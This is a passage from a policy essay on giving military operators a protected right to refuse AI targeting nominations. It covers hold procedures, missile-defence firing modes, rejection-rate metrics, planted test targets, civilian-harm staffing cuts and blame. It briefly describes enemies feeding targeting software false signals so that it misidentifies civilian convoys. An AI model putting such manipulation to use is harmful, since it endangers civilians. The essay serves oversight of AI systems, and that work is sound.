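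The legal officer would have a script of five questions. One is whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI," which addresses the risk of two checks relying on the same database. Another is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. This is a good way to draw out a doubt, but the script doesn't include extra time to resolve it. All five questions have to fit into the 30 seconds allowed for legal advice, which leaves six seconds for each.

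The last proposal is a review after each AI-derived strike that records the model, the confidence score and how people verified the target. These records would supply much of the log described above. But because the review follows a strike, refusals might go unrecorded, and the unit could not then learn whether they were right.

The article ends by telling readers, "You can say no." None of its five procedures sets out what happens after someone refuses, or protects that person. But the article presents them as prompts for units to develop, and it also asks for larger reforms, including a published matrix that sets a standard for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and AI role. With five phases, three tempos and three roles, the matrix would have 45 cells, which the article deliberately leaves empty. The cells could set the length of a hold, perhaps a day for a deliberate strike and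 ten minutes for a strike against a target that has just appeared.

### Missile defence needs a different rule

In a planned strike, silence can safely mean no. A crew under missile attack can hold fire only as long as the countdown allows:

*longest possible hold = time left to launch − time the crew needs to fire*

With 55 seconds left and ten needed to fire, a Patriot crew could hold for 45 seconds. That may be enough for a second radio call but not for an independent review. The hold would have to expire by itself and return control to the rule in force, which in automatic mode means the battery fires.

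Commanders therefore have to settle most refusals beforehand. They can put an airline route under weapons hold, which bars automatic fire there. They can require an operator's consent for each launch on quiet days and switch to automatic mode during a barrage. They can decide which faults should end automatic firing. For instance, if a ship's identification equipment fails, the crew could return to approving each launch until someone repairs it. The outgoing watch would have to tell the incoming watch about the failure.

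The operator's right to refuse would then apply mainly when the captain approves these settings. A sailor who thinks that a firing rule would target friendly jets could call a hold on the rule, and the captain would have hours to answer instead of seconds. In Kuwait, someone could have questioned the broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile before the Tornado took off.

Crews should be able to make a simple stop call even in automatic mode, because some warnings arrive only after firing begins. On USS Gettysburg, a shout of "abort" prevented an attack on a third jet. Crews need to know that such a call may lead to deaths if the threat is real, and that they are still protected if they make it honestly.

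### How to tell whether the right is real

Refusals are easy to count, and the count can expose a review that isn't working. Suppose software is wrong in 10% of its nominations and operators reject 1%. Of 1,000 nominations, 100 are wrong and operators reject ten. Even if all ten rejections are correct, 90 of the 100 errors pass. In general, when operators reject fewer nominations than the software gets wrong:

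*smallest share of errors that pass = 1 − (rejection rate ÷ error rate)*

| Operators reject | Errors that pass, at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | At least 99% |
| 1% | At least 90% |
| 5% | At least 50% |
| 10% or more | Possibly none |

The true figure is usually worse, because some rejections are mistaken. If only six of the ten rejections in the example are right, 94% of the errors pass.

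Judging operators by how often they reject the software's nominations requires an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. If it is wrong only 1% of the time, operators who reject 1% of nominations may be catching every error. Operators who reject many more could be rejecting valid targets. A separate team could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of nominations, including approved ones, against other sources. The team would need to repeat the check whenever the supplier changes the model.

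Planting false targets would measure operators' skill more directly. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting unit could insert nominations it knows are wrong, along with verified valid ones to catch operators who reject everything. If an operator rejects 35 of 50 false targets, the best estimate is that they catch 70%, but because of chance, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. If they reject seven of ten, the range widens to about 40% to 89%, so a unit should be wary of judging individuals on a few tests.

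The method also has serious limits. A false nomination must never reach a weapon, so the software has to remove it after the operator's decision and before anyone can fire. Operators may learn to recognise the fakes, or approve a strange-looking real target because they assume it is a test. If the unit plants many fakes, operators will be more alert than usual. Testers can also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Testers working from the same outdated database as the targeting staff would have listed the Minab school as a valid target.

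Planted targets test whether people notice errors, but a right to refuse also requires that they can refuse under pressure. An exercise could test this by having a senior officer press for a strike that the operator has reason to doubt. For real refusals, the log should record whether anyone struck the target anyway, who approved the strike, and whether the person who refused kept their post and was promoted at the normal rate. If nobody has called a hold in thousands of nominations, reviewers should find out why before they attribute this to the software's accuracy.

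### Who would do the checking?

A second authority needs staff. If operators refused 115 of 1,000 nominations, as the competent reviewer in the earlier calculation did, and each hold took ten minutes to resolve, the work would take about 19 hours a day, or two to three people on eight-hour shifts. Recent American experience suggests that even small review teams are hard to keep.

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. It created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and put specialists in the regional commands. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that these specialists sometimes acted as a "red team" that argued against strikes, much as a second authority would.

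The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May that the department had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. In February 2025, it had mostly completed seven and partially completed four (six and five in the report's appendix). Senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the center that same month. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but staff left or moved to other jobs, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for red-team instructors.

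ProPublica reports that the programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen before the war with Iran. Centcom said it needed at least nine people to function, but its team went from 16 people to one, who could not cover three shifts a day. The whole programme had cost roughly $80 million a year.

Some of the problems predate the cuts. The inspector general also blamed slow hiring and a committee that did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a House hearing that reorganisation explained some of the disruption and that the Pentagon was still committed to reducing civilian harm, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). The House committee's senior Democrat, Adam Smith, told him the programme was seemingly "being gutted." A former official of the center told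 The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

The inspector general found that the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, had not standardised how confident intelligence staff must be before an officer can declare positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked it only to standardise terminology. The finding bears directly on refusals because, whoever is right about the plan, two commands could still resolve the same doubt in opposite ways.

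The Army also stopped funding a database of civilian harm, which testers had found unusable in its unfinished state. Without good records of harm, the military cannot estimate how many approved targets were wrong, so it cannot run the rejection-rate test. According to The Intercept, the commander of the war in Iran said on the day of the report's release that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools.

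The inspector general studied whether the department carried out its plan, not whether the plan saved lives, so the report does not show that a full staff would have caught the mistake at Minab. But when Hegseth polled the commanders in early 2025, none supported abolishing the programme, and Centcom warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff.

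Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian-protection work. Such a tool could help a small team get through more cases, but if it drew on the same records as the targeting software, it would probably repeat the same mistakes.

### Should control sit in the design instead?

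Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the moment before firing is the worst time to correct a machine. He imagines a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Soldiers there judge each white van by context, such as its movements and timing. Santoro argues that engineers can in principle build those cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a person, and that nobody should stake lives on them if they are only intuition under stress.

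Santoro also rejects the reply that war is too unpredictable for software. He argues that if a model trained on extensive data can't handle a situation, a tired operator probably can't either. He thinks commanders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, so that the balance doesn't vary between operators. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of second-guessing individual decisions.

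For missile defence, this argument largely supports settling refusals through modes and zones. It is weaker for planned strikes. Santoro's argument concerns an operator under extreme time pressure who has no more information than the system, whereas someone reviewing a building can have both time and another source. Engineers also may not have built a cue into a model, even if they could have. The visible play area at Minab, for example, was missing from the target file.

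His monitors would also need records of individual disagreements. If ten operators see a bus where the software reports a missile carrier, the monitors can spot the pattern only if each operator recorded what they saw. A hold leaves commanders to decide how to weigh one kind of error against another, because the operator only asks for a check and the second authority applies the commander's policy.

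### False legitimacy and misplaced blame

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that decision-support software can undermine human judgment as much as an autonomous weapon does. When the software generates a finished target profile, the operator loses the context needed to judge whether the target is lawful. The operator's approval then gives the public a false impression that someone took proper care. Villar has no such objection to software that only presents information and leaves people to identify the targets.

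A right to refuse could deepen this problem, because a government could cite it as proof of control even if nobody ever used it. Publishing the results of the rejection test would make that harder. Recording an observation first and opening the underlying sources to the reviewer would bring the work closer to what Villar accepts. If reviewers repeatedly refuse a category of nominations for the same reason, the second authority should have to suspend the whole category until someone has checked whether the rule for choosing those targets is bad.

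The operator may also be blamed for the system's failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Writing about targeting in Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), Khyati Singh similarly argues that placing the whole burden on the final operator ignores how little agency a person has without the time or information to contest a machine's confident output.

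For operators, the most serious objection to a right to refuse is that it could expose them to blame for strikes they approve. After a mistaken strike, an investigator could ask why the operator didn't refuse, and "I had 20 seconds" might sound like an excuse. The protection should therefore cover honest approvals as well as honest refusals. The log should name whoever set the review time, confidence threshold and staffing level, so that investigators can question them too.

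Singh proposes three tests that investigators could use to judge whether an operator had real control. The operator should be able to explain why the software recommended the target and what errors the software tends to make, have enough time for a legal assessment, and be free to dismiss any recommendation, even on a "gut feeling." If the commander's arrangements made any of these impossible, the commander should bear most of the responsibility for the approval. An operator who knowingly approved an attack on civilians would still be responsible for it.

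### Abuse and deception

A person who opposes the war, or works for the enemy, could hold every nomination. If they held 100 a day, a second authority who spent ten minutes on each would need almost 17 hours to review them. The deadline does not solve this in planned strikes, because unresolved holds block the attack. Reviewers of the log would have to look for people whose holds rarely reveal a problem, using planted targets to distinguish poor judgment from bad luck. A commander could then retrain or reassign such a person without punishing them, and prosecute only with evidence of deliberate obstruction. Crews would also have to authenticate a hold called by radio, as they can with an abort call.

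An enemy who knows what makes operators hesitate can exploit it, such as by parking launchers beside schools or keeping children near a headquarters. Using civilians as shields is illegal, but under Additional Protocol I the attacking force must still protect them. Commanders already have to consider civilians near a target, so a hold delays an attack but adds no new restriction. In air defence, an attacker might fly along a route the defenders have placed under weapons hold. Defenders can change the routes their own aircraft use, keep the boundaries secret and let crews fire manually at a confirmed attacker, but they can't easily move an airline route.

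Enemies can also exploit targeting software that nobody questions. They might feed it false signals so that it labels a civilian convoy as a column of launchers, in the hope that an attack will discredit the side that carried it out. Anyone who looked at the video and recorded "buses" would have a chance to stop the attack.
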